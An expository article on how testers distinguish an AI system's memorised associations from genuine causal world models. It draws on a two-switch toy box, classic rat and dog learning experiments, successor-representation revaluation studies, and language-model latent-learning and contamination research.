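# Testing AI predictions under causal rules absent from training

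## Why a correct prediction can come from memory alone

A system that correctly predicts what happens next may have derived the outcome from knowledge of how things work, or it may have remembered what followed in a similar situation. Tests with untrained causal rules are meant to tell these apart, since the prediction is the same either way. The tester makes outcomes depend on a rule that the system never met in training, gives it some evidence about that rule, and checks whether its predictions follow the rule or its earlier experience. The system can be a language model, a game-playing program, a robot or an animal.

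Some of the vocabulary comes from research on how animals and people learn. Griffiths and Thorwart (2017), in *Effects of Outcome Predictability on Human Learning*, use "cue" for the event a learner bases a prediction on and "outcome" for the event predicted. A *contingency* is a dependence of an outcome on a condition or an action, such as "pressing A lights the lamp". Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, compares the probability of the outcome with and without the cue. If the two probabilities are equal, there is no contingency, however often the cue and outcome occur together. Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, use a finer measure, the share of a learner's uncertainty about the outcome that the cue removes.

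A learner can store much less than the full contingency in the world. A *cue-outcome pairing* is a stored link between something observed and what followed it, with no explanation of why it followed. A *cue-follower* is a system that answers from such pairings, or from their similarity to the present case.

A *causal rule* is a regularity that fixes what happens next, including after an intervention. A *world model*, as used here, is an internal representation of causal rules from which a system can derive outcomes it has not observed. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people also apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of system dynamics, and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A large enough store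 of pairings could arguably meet that definition, so it does not help identify cue-followers. The narrower sense fits a distinction in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) between a predictor, which gives what is likely to come next, and a causal model, which specifies mechanisms and so lets one work out the effect of an intervention.

### A box with two switches

Picture a box with two switches, A and B, and three devices: a lamp, a fan and a bell. Switch A lights the lamp. The lit lamp starts the fan, say through a light sensor. Switch B rings the bell. During training the system watches somebody press neither switch, A alone, B alone, or both, many times over and equally often, and sees what the devices do. A cue-follower comes away with a lookup table:

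| Switches pressed | Lamp | Fan | Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | dark | still | silent |
| A | lit | turning | silent |
| B | dark | still | ringing |
| A and B | lit | turning | ringing |

A system with a world model holds three rules instead:

- lamp lit := A pressed
- fan turning := lamp lit
- bell ringing := B pressed

This is a small structural causal model, a format developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) explains that each variable inside the system has one equation, which computes it from its direct causes. The sign ":=" means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. When asked about A, the model-holder computes the lamp from the switch and then the fan from the lamp, while the cue-follower reads the second row. Across all four rows, they give the same answer for every device, twelve answers in total.

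The table and the rule chain differ in what they imply about an intervention. In the training data, the fan turns exactly when the lamp is lit. That pattern doesn't show whether one drives the other or switch A controls both directly, but the rule chain does. Suppose the lamp is dark and somebody spins the fan with a finger. Pearl models an intervention by making the smallest change to the equations that forces the new value, so the fan's equation becomes "turning" and the others stay the same. The lamp's equation depends only on A, so the lamp stays dark. The table has no row for a hand-spun fan, and every row with a turning fan also has a lit lamp. Eelen similarly warns that an animal's response to a correlation does not by itself imply that the animal understands it.

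### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The usual check in machine learning is to train on part of the data and test on the rest, split at random. This is useless for the switch box, because every held-back trial is one of the four presses and the table has a row for each. Both systems would still score 100% after a million more trials.

In richer domains, the held-out cases have new details, so copying alone fails and a good score shows that the system generalises, but not which rule it uses. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted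 category. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing a network on more pictures of the same kind can't reveal which of these rules it has learned.

The mathematics behind held-out testing also covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates a standard guarantee for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with n random examples. If the true rule takes k bits to write down, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's error on new cases from that source is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.7%.

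Their own example is a small lookup table. The task is to accept a string of digits if it consists of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, and the training set is every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings is right on all the training data but wrongly rejects 000111. The guarantee relies on the learner preferring simpler rules, but the list may well be shorter to write than the general rule, so this preference can favour the list.

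*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error of a learner that has only observations. If two causal models fit every observation but disagree on some share of the possible interventions, no guess can match both models where they disagree. For at least one model compatible with the observations, the learner's guess must therefore be wrong, on average, on at least half that share of interventions. More data does not lower the bound if the source never produces the cases that would distinguish the models. In the paper's experiment on images of three handwritten digits, ink colour tracked digit size. Standard image classifiers trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the experimenters edited single digits, the classifiers departed from the shape-based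 answer on 26% of edits, as often as labels based on ink colour would.

Something similar can happen with real laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for held-out solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's.

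Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces. They fed it continuous coordinates, added noise to its training inputs and limited its context to the last few positions. With a long context, it instead fitted an ellipse to the whole track and continued the curve. Both methods can predict an orbit, so accurate forecasts don't show which one a network uses.

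### Three changes to the box

To tell the systems apart, the tester has to change what a press does. Assume for now that both systems have evidence of the change, that the model-holder updates its rules accordingly, and that the cue-follower keeps answering from the row that best matches the switches.

| Change | Press | Lookup table predicts | Rule chain predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added rule: a turning fan raises a flag | A | lamp lit, fan turning, nothing about a flag | lamp lit, fan turning, flag up |
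| Reversed rule: the fan turns only while the lamp is dark | A | lamp lit, fan turning | lamp lit, fan still |
| B rewired from the bell to the lamp | B | lamp dark, fan still, bell ringing | lamp lit, fan turning, bell silent |

The flag example is a small *new-rule test*. The model-holder adds a fourth line, "flag up := fan turning", and the chain now runs from switch A to the flag going up, which the model-holder has never seen a press cause. In full-sized versions, the tester invents the rules of a whole environment, and the system must learn them during the test.

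Reversing the lamp-fan rule creates an *altered-rule test*, in which the domain stays familiar and one known rule changes. "A lit lamp starts the fan" is now the *default rule*, the familiar rule that training favours and the test contradicts. Errors are unusually informative in this test because a system that answers "fan turning" after A has given the default rule's answer, whereas silence about an unfamiliar flag could have many causes. However, an average over all devices can hide these errors. Over the four possible presses, the old table is always wrong about the fan and always right about the lamp and the bell, so it would still score eight out of twelve.

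The rewired switch is a *recombination test*, which combines rules or conditions that appeared only separately in training. Training included people pressing B and a lit lamp starting the fan, but B never started the fan. Only pressing B alone exposes every error in the table. The table is still entirely correct when A is pressed alone or neither switch is pressed.

A lookup table keyed to the switches is a weak baseline. A system that relies on memorized cues could also have stored the pairing of a lit lamp with a turning fan. If told that switch B now lights the lamp, it could combine the two pairings and answer "fan turning" without understanding what causes what. Whether that counts as a primitive world model is partly a matter of definition. The test with the hand-spun fan would still expose the system if its pairing works in both directions, because it would wrongly predict that the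 lamp is lit.

### How a new rule reaches the system

If the tester secretly changes the box, both systems fail. After a silent reversal, a model-holder whose chain still contains "fan turning := lamp lit" gives the same wrong answer as the cue-follower, but its failure shows only that it lacked information. Vafa and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which says, loosely, that if any function could have generated the data, no learning method does better on average than any other. If the box has a switch C with an arbitrary effect, any system can only guess that effect before the first press. A fair test therefore has to convey the rule without giving away the answer, and testers do this by stating the rule, demonstrating it or letting the system explore.

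The most direct method is to state the new rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat the right answer to a task as depending on an input and a "world", meaning the conditions in force. An ordinary held-out test changes only the input, whereas they keep the kind of task and change the world by describing the new conditions in the prompt. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. A system might fail because it didn't understand the stated conditions, so they add a much simpler question that depends on the same conditions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

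When the rule is demonstrated, the system has to infer it from examples, and the tester has to choose how many to show. For the reversed box, showing only that the fan turns when nobody presses anything is too little, because a fan that now runs all the time would also fit. Adding a trial in which A stops the fan makes reversal the natural reading. The tester can then ask about B. The cue-follower has overwritten its rows for no press and for A, but it still predicts from its old row for B that the fan will stay still, whereas under the revised chain the fan turns. If the tester had demonstrated all four presses, the cue-follower could have copied the results, and the test would be worthless.

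In exploration, the system gathers its own evidence. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the system first acts in an unfamiliar environment, which it can reset at will, and receives no reward. It is then given a goal in a modified version of that environment. This is closer to how an agent would meet a new rule in practice, but it adds another way to fail, because a system that never tried switch B has no evidence about B, however well it reasons.

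### Systems that act without stating a prediction

So far we have assumed that the system states its prediction, but many systems only act. They have what Zhu calls a policy, a mapping from the task and what has happened so far to the next action. Suppose such a system is asked to make the fan turn, and it presses A. It may have run through the rule chain or found the right row in a table, or it may press A whenever the task is the fan, without predicting anything. If it still presses A after the reversal, the tester cannot tell whether it wrongly predicts that the fan will turn or makes no prediction at all. Warrier and colleagues raise the same worry about benchmarks that measure only task success, because memorised policies can score highly on them.

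How much we can infer about an environment from an agent's policy depends on the goals the policy can handle. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we cannot infer how probable any outcome is from a policy that is optimal only for immediate goals. For example, pressing A is the best way to light the lamp on the next step whether A works every time or one time in ten, as long as nothing else works better.

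When goals are longer, an agent's choices can reveal the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. When a competent agent chooses between two incompatible sequences of sub-goals, its choice shows which sequence is more likely to succeed, and an observer can estimate the probabilities from enough of these choices. If the agent handles up to n sub-goals in sequence, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, the estimate of a true probability P is off by at most the square root of 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)). This limit is 0.1 when P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0.

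The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, and it shows that the information is present in the policy, but not that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing the causal relation between two things that change at the same moment, but that it needs this knowledge to adapt to a changed environment. For example, if the lamp and the fan come on at the same instant, a system can master every task the original box allows without knowing whether the lamp drives the fan.

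## Tests from animal learning and what each rules out

Psychologists faced the switch box problem long before anyone trained a neural network on it. A rat that runs straight to the food may know the maze, or it may have a habit of making certain turns because food used to follow them. From the late 1920s on, experimenters tried to separate these explanations by letting an animal learn one situation, changing something, and recording what the animal did before it could practise under the new conditions. Many tests of AI systems still follow these designs. Each design rules out some simple explanations of success but not others, and psychologists took decades to work out which.

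### Mazes without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, at Berkeley, ran three groups of rats through a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day. The other two found an empty goal box and ate later in their home cages, until food appeared in the maze on day three for one group and day seven for the other. While the box was empty, these rats entered blind alleys almost as often as they had at the start. Right after their first meal in the maze, they made far fewer of these errors. Blodgett concluded that the rats had been learning the layout without showing it, which he called *latent learning*.

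Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a 14-unit maze. Their key group first found food on day 11. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*, based on their data, shows these rats doing as well on day 12 as rats that had found food every day. This was hard to explain under the stimulus-response theory of the time, in which learning a maze means strengthening the turns that lead to a reward. If that were right, ten days without a reward should have taught the rats very little, and a single meal should not have made up the difference.

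Still, the rats had eaten in the maze once before their behaviour changed, so it is debatable how much that run taught them. Tolman thought that Spence and Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, had a better demonstration. They used a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For seven days, they ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty down each arm twice a day. After each run, the rat went back to a cage with other rats, a mild reward that was the same for both arms. The experimenters then made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first trial after this change, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty rats right.

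That is a *first response*, meaning behaviour on the first exposure to a contingency, before feedback can teach a new pairing. It rules out the explanation that reward had strengthened the correct turn, since neither turn had been rewarded more than the other. It does not show that the rats had a map, because learning two cue-outcome pairings, left with food and right with water, would be enough to pass.

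### Blocked routes

In another 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik gave rats three routes to food: short, medium and long. The short and medium routes joined for their last stretch. Rats learned to prefer the short route, and to take the medium one when a barrier closed the short route before the junction. The experimenters then put the barrier in the shared stretch, closing both routes. A rat that tries its habitual routes in order of preference should back out of the short route and try the medium one next. Most of the rats went straight to the long route, which makes sense only if they had somehow registered that the other two shared the blocked stretch.

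This changes what leads to what, and the rats had no practice with the consequences. Later detour tests of networks trained on taxi routes use the same idea.

An animal can also succeed at a detour by approaching a cue it associates with food. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats for 12 runs on a roundabout path to a food box, then blocked the path and offered new ones that fanned out in different directions. The path chosen most often ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. However, a lamp near the food box had shone along the last stretch of the trained route, so a rat that had only learned to associate the lamp with food could have picked a path towards the lamp.

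Ritchie then trained 50 rats on a T-shaped maze, with food at one end of the crossbar for half of them and at the other end for the rest, and rotated the starting path and table 180 degrees before the test. Of the 42 rats that chose a path, most headed for the correct side of the room but not the exact spot. Tolman took this to mean that their maps were broader than a memorised strip of turns but still incomplete. A system may therefore learn only part of an environment's structure.

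### Changing what an outcome is worth

Two other designs don't involve changing routes. In 1939 Wilfred Brogden presented dogs with a light and a sound together 200 times, and nothing else. He then paired one of these signals with a shock to the leg until the dogs lifted the leg in response to that signal. Finally he presented the other signal, which had never been paired with a shock. The dogs often lifted the leg, while dogs that had not gone through the first stage rarely did, so the response was not just general jumpiness about signals. Brogden called the effect *sensory preconditioning*.

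Sensory preconditioning shows that animals can combine two pairings they learned separately, light with sound and sound with shock, which takes more than looking up a single learned pairing. But they need not combine them during the test. When a dog hears the sound and gets a shock, the sound may remind it of the light, so that it comes to fear the light directly. The dog would then have nothing to work out when the light comes on in the test.

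*Outcome devaluation* tests whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Then, away from the lever, they made some rats ill after they ate the earned food and others ill after they ate the free food. When the lever was returned, the rats averse to the earned food pressed it less than the others did. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

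During the test, the lever produced no food. If it had still delivered pellets, a rat could have pressed out of habit, tasted something revolting, and stopped. Its falling press rate would then show only ordinary learning from a bad experience. Without food, the rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the food. After long training, animals often fail this test and keep working for food they no longer want.

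Researchers have also run devaluation tests on food-storing jays. To pass the lever test, an animal needs only a stored link between the lever and a particular food, and an up-to-date liking or disgust for that food. The lever still works as it did before. Latent learning tests are similar, since the rat's needs change, or the food's location starts to matter, while the maze stays the same. Only the tests that block a route change the rules.

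### Three ways to store the future

The strategies that might explain these results have names in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. They differ in what the learner stores and what it computes only when it makes a choice.

A *cached value* is a single number that estimates the total reward to come from a state (a situation the learner can be in) or an action. After each experience, the learner moves the value of a state slightly towards the reward received there plus the value of the state that followed. Choosing takes little computation because the learner just compares numbers, but the numbers contain no information about where the reward comes from.

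In Tolman and Honzik's maze, the simplest learner of this kind would have learned slowly. Its first meal would raise only the value of the last unit, its second would raise the value of the unit before that, and it would need about 14 rewarded runs to raise the value of the entrance. Variants that credit a whole run at once learn faster, but they also credit the wrong turns made on that run.

A *full transition model* stores the reward in each state and which state follows each action taken there. To choose, the learner chains these steps together to find which actions lead to food. This takes more work at the moment of choice, and a change to any one step immediately affects every route through it.

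Between the two lies the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The learner stores how often it can expect to visit each later state from where it is now. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write this as a table M with one row for each starting state s and one column for each state s′:

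M(s, s′) = the expected value of Σ γᵗ × [1 if the learner is in s′ after t steps, otherwise 0]

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant visits count for less. The value of a state is then the expected number of visits to each state times the reward there, added up:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all s′

The learner can update M through the same small adjustments used for cached values, and it does not have to simulate any steps when it chooses. If a reward changes, putting the new R into the sum updates all the values at once. If a connection between states changes, M keeps the old visit counts until the learner has travelled from the affected starting points again.

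Latent learning therefore does not separate the successor representation from a full model. A rat that wanders through an unrewarded maze can fill in M, and after the first meal every place from which it expects to reach the goal box gains value. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning this way. M also depends on how the learner behaved while filling it in, because the visit counts are based on the learner continuing to behave that way. Devaluation does not separate the two either, nor does sensory preconditioning if the shock is treated as a new property of the sound. If the shock is instead treated as a new state that follows the sound, a row of M learned from the light alone has no entry for it.

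### One design, two changes

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues published an experiment on people that separates all three strategies. It has six states and two paths:

- 1 → 3 → 5, where state 5 pays 10
- 2 → 4 → 6, where state 6 pays 1

After enough practice, every strategy assigns a value of 10 to state 1 and 1 to state 2, so an agent using any of them prefers to start from state 1. With no discounting, M(1, 5) = 1 and M(1, 6) = 0, so the successor representation gives V(1) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10. For state 2, M(2, 5) = 0 and M(2, 6) = 1, so V(2) = 0 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1.

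The experimenter then swaps the rewards, so that state 5 gives a reward of 1 and state 6 gives a reward of 10. The learner discovers the swap by starting only from states 3 and 4, without revisiting states 1 or 2. It must then say whether it would rather start from state 1 or state 2.

The cached-value learner updates states 3 and 4 but has had no new experience of states 1 and 2, so their values are still 10 and 1 and it makes the wrong choice. The successor representation still has M(1, 5) = 1 and now has R(5) = 1, so V(1) = 1. Likewise, V(2) = 10, so the successor learner correctly switches to state 2. The full model steps through 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6, computes values of 1 and 10, and also switches.

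In the other version, the rewards stay where they were and the experimenter swaps the connections, so that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. The learner again practises only from 3 and 4. Those states now yield 1 and 10, as they did after the reward swap, so state 2 is again the better start. The full model chains 1 → 3 → 6 and 2 → 4 → 5 and correctly chooses state 2. The successor representation has corrected its rows for states 3 and 4, but its row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5. It computes V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 1 and still chooses state 1, even though state 1 leads only to state 3, which it now values at 1.

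| Strategy | After training: V(1), V(2) | Rewards swapped | Connections swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10, 1: start at 1 | 10, 1: start at 1 (wrong) | 10, 1: start at 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 10, 1: start at 1 | 1, 10: start at 2 | 10, 1: start at 1 (wrong) |
| Full transition model | 10, 1: start at 1 | 1, 10: start at 2 | 1, 10: start at 2 |

The two versions are called *reward revaluation* and *transition revaluation*. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers had traditionally taken success in either as a sign that the learner had a full model. As the table shows, a learner can succeed after a reward swap by using stored visit counts, which contain no rule about what each single step leads to.

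### What people did

People fell between the strategies. In the first experiment, 58 participants played 20 short games in which they watched sequences of pictures and then marked on a scale which starting picture they preferred. Eight games had a reward swap, eight had a swap of connections and four had no change. Preferences shifted most after a reward swap. They shifted less after a swap of connections, but clearly more than in the games with no change, where they hardly moved. Participants took longest to answer after a swap of connections.

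A full model alone predicts equal shifts in both conditions, and a successor representation alone predicts no shift when the connections change. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people combine the two, and a weighted mixture fitted the averages well. This fit is weak evidence by itself because the mixture has two adjustable numbers, one for the overall size of the shifts and one for the relative weight of the two strategies. It could therefore match almost any pair of averages in which the reward condition shows the larger shift.

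The unequal shifts could also occur without a successor representation, if people use a full model but learn new connections more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study using a similar task, simulates such a learner. With each observation, the learner closes 90% of the gap between its old estimate and the new reward, but only 30% of the gap for connections. At those rates, three observations of a reward swap in the six-state example leave state 2 ahead of state 1 by almost the full 9 points. Three observations of swapped connections move the learner's estimate of the connections only 66% of the way to the new ones. It then values state 1 at about 4.1 and state 2 at about 6.9, a lead of under 3 points, so a little noise in its choices would produce more errors than after the reward swap.

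Momennejad and colleagues included a condition in their second experiment, called *policy revaluation*, that bears on this. They analysed data from 88 participants, who moved a figure through the rooms of a castle. From the first room, participants could go to room 2 or room 3, and from there to a final room with money in it. In the policy revaluation condition, a large reward appeared in a final room that participants could reach from room 2 but had not been choosing. The connections between rooms did not change, so a full-model learner that is slow only when connections change should do as well here as after an ordinary reward change. A successor representation should fail, because its visit counts for the first room are based on the old choice in room 2.

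People had about as much difficulty in the policy condition as when the connections changed. In the study's regression, the odds of switching to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a change of connections, and about 1.9 times as high as in the policy condition. This result is much better evidence for stored visit counts than the fitted mixture was. It doesn't settle whether each person combines two strategies or different people use different ones, because each participant made only one test choice per condition.

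A learner can also pass by replaying old experiences between learning about the change and facing the choice, and updating its stored values from them. For example, a cached-value learner may have stored the experience of moving from state 1 to state 3. If it replays that step after either swap, it lowers the value of state 1 to match state 3, which is now worth 1. At the test it only has to look up the stored value, which is already correct. Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with a reward-revaluation task in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* and concluded that people's planning draws on replay during pauses.

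A correct first response therefore shows that the learner combined the old step with the new information, but not when. The timing seems less important than memory of the step itself for the question of whether a system derives its expectations, because replay requires a record that 1 leads to 3.

### From rats and people to language models

In 2023 Momennejad and colleagues turned both kinds of revaluation, along with detours and shortcuts, into written problems for language models, in a test set called CogEval. The models of that time, including GPT-4, handled some of the simpler layouts. On others they invented connections or got caught in loops. Those scores are too old to show how well current models would do.

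A written problem also differs from the original experiments because the prompt contains the old and new connections together. The model can reread the whole layout before it answers, while a rat can use only what it stored at the time. To repeat the rat's situation, the tester has to put the first stage into training and leave it out of the prompt.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, define the term as learning information that is irrelevant to the present task but useful for a later one. They argue that neural networks do this badly when they have to rely on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a model has learned from the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and can say whom Plato taught. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can also say who taught Aristotle. Without the sentence, it tends to fail on that question, although it has learned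 the fact and how to reverse it.

The simplest experiment used invented facts about 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". A transformer trained from scratch on all 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of their reversals scored close to zero on the other 200 reversals, despite having so many examples of how reversal works.

The results of a second experiment are harder to attribute to word order. It used 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned code symbols to 40 input symbols. The model saw every codebook's complete definition, but for some codebooks the encoding exercises left out certain symbols. Afterwards the model could recite the definitions, including the unused pairs, and could encode with those pairs if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it encoded them no better than chance.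 The model could use each pair from memory only in the task where it had practised that pair, much as a cached value reflects the reward in force when the learner stored it.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a second model *oracle retrieval*. Before each question, they placed at least one relevant training document in the prompt, usually among irrelevant ones. This model did very well on both the held-out reversals and the unused code pairs. Neither irrelevant documents alone nor much larger training batches produced a similar gain. The model also had to learn to use the retrieved documents from training examples that showed a fact and its use side by side. Without those examples, it got only about 12% of the reversals and about 6% of the code test right, even with retrieval.

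#### Goals passed but never sought

Their navigation experiment is the closest to Blodgett's and Tolman's. An agent moved through mazes of small rooms, seeing only a 5-by-5 patch of squares around it. Each maze contained 20 objects. In training, 15 served as goals. The agent passed the other five many times but never had to find them. In the test, it had to go to one of those five.

In one version, agents learned by trial and error on 3,072 mazes. In another, they learned to imitate the best routes in 100 mazes. Both versions also trained the agents to reconstruct or predict what they saw, so they could not ignore the objects that were not goals.

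Agents without retrieval did much worse on the five objects they had never sought than on the familiar goals. They found some, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that wandering will sometimes succeed. Retrieving earlier episodes significantly raised the success rate in both versions, though the rate stayed far below that for familiar goals. With only 100 mazes, the agents that learned by trial and error failed to generalise well even with retrieval.

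The retrieval gain does not prove that the agent has a map. In the imitation version, the experimenters supplied episodes from the same maze that contained the goal object and started at or near the agent's current position. Such an episode may include most of the route, so an agent could follow it until the object came into view. That is closer to Tolman's strip of memorised turns than to planning a new path. A harder test would supply episodes that cross the maze in other directions, so that the agent had to combine parts of several episodes.

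The baseline failures are easier to interpret, but they show only that small networks failed to use information from their weights, not that larger models always do. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to answer as Latent's AI, the models sometimes replied in German.

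A model may need only association for that, linking "Latent" to "Pangolin" and "Pangolin" to German without understanding who makes what. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same thing in a fourth experiment, which used facts about categories. When similar entities shared many attributes, even the model without retrieval did fairly well on held-out reversals. Its scores fell when the experimenters chose wrong answers that were as closely associated with the question as the right one. A test of derived predictions needs such wrong answers, or a model that only follows associations will pass it.

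### Training without a reward

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models show latent learning. In reinforcement learning for these models, the model usually writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. An answer's *advantage* is how far its score is above or below that average. Xiong and colleagues added an earlier phase in which they skipped the checking and set every answer's advantage to 1, so the model trained on its own answers, right or wrong. A penalty kept it close to the original model.

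They tried this on six text models and two models that operate graphical interfaces. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, taking each run at its best:

| Model | Before | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
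| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every text model improved in the unrewarded phase, and every one scored slightly higher after both phases than after the rewarded phase alone. On interface tasks, the smaller of the two models gained a lot from the unrewarded phase. On one benchmark, its rate of choosing the right type of action rose from 38.3% to 67.3%. The larger model gained little and got worse on several measures.

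The final advantage of the two-phase training is small, and some of it depends on very few questions. The biggest gap, 3.1 points for Qwen 1.5B, comes mostly from two competition sets where a single question is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. Five extra correct answers account for about 2.5 of the 3.1 points. Xiong and colleagues also list 500 training steps for each phase on mathematics. If the two-phase models completed both phases, they had twice as much training as the models they narrowly beat.

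The gains from the unrewarded phase are larger, but the comparison with rats fails because the information came from a different source. Blodgett's rats were learning about a maze they had never seen, whereas a language model that trains on its own answers to mathematics questions learns nothing new about mathematics from outside. It can become more consistent in producing the kind of answer it already tends to give.

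On a set of school-level word problems, Llama 8B started at 23.0%, about half the score of the smaller Llama 3B, and rose to 64.4% after training on its own output without any reward. A larger model of the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic. Llama 8B probably often gave its answers in an unusable form at first, and much of its gain seems to have come from formatting them more consistently.

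Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the unrewarded phase cannot lower expected performance. The proof assumes that wherever the model's probabilities differ from the original model's, they have moved towards better answers, which is most of what it concludes. At the first step the two sets of probabilities are identical, and the theorem's formula leaves the model unchanged.

The results are evidence that a phase without rewards can improve a model and perhaps help later training. They don't show derived predictions, because the tasks were of the same kind before and after rewards were introduced, and no rule changed. In a design closer to Spence and Lippitt's, the tester would let a model explore an unfamiliar program without a goal, then set a task that requires a menu it had only passed, and score its first attempt. To tell whether it had learned a full model of the program or only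 stored visit counts, the tester would also have to change where one of the inner menus leads, let it discover the change from that menu alone, and then start it from the opening screen.

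## How testers establish that a rule was absent from training

Testers often cannot see a language model's training data, and open training sets are too large for anyone to read, so it is hard to confirm that a rule was absent from training. Researchers use *contamination* to mean that the training data contain test items or close equivalents, and *leakage* to mean that information the design should have kept out got in by any route. Either can make a remembered answer look like a derived one.

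### Three grades of absence

"Absent from training" can mean that the case is new, that a pairing of known elements is new, or that the rule itself is new. Each kind of novelty rules out a different alternative explanation for a correct answer.

| What is new | Example with the switch box | Explanation removed | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | Pressing A on a box of another colour | The system remembers this very trial | It remembers what followed similar trials |
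| The pairing | B, rewired to the lamp, makes the fan turn | It has stored "press B, fan turns" | It joins two stored pairings |
| The rule | A turning fan raises a flag | It remembers the rule | It guesses from a similar rule |

Testers sometimes treat evidence that a test case is new as evidence that the rule or fact it tests was absent from training. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) describes *Jeopardy!* clues that aired after a model's training ended as "genuinely unseen", but a new clue may ask for a fact that encyclopedias have contained for a century.

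### Choosing or searching the training data

The most direct method is for testers to choose the training data themselves. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained networks built like GPT-2, an early language model, on arithmetic without zero, then tested them on problems that require it. The networks had difficulty even with simple cases, although earlier training on language helped. That language training could also have exposed them to zero, which is common in ordinary prose, so a tester would have to check the prose as well as the arithmetic before calling zero new to the networks.

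Some larger models learn only from old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call these "vintage" models and present one, talkie, trained on text from before 1931. The cutoff should exclude every later discovery, but in practice later information gets in. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that talkie could name the US president in 1936. Their own model, TypewriterLM, had a cutoff of 1913 but contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to library records that dated a journal or series by its first year, which let later volumes pass the filter.

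Teaching a model to follow instructions can add leakage because modern people or models usually write the example answers. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) shows that leakage disappears only if both the original training text and the instruction examples are free of it. Luo and colleagues accepted an example answer only if all its words, apart from a short list of function words, came from a source passage written before the cutoff. But a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for one of their two instruction sets, which people then checked.

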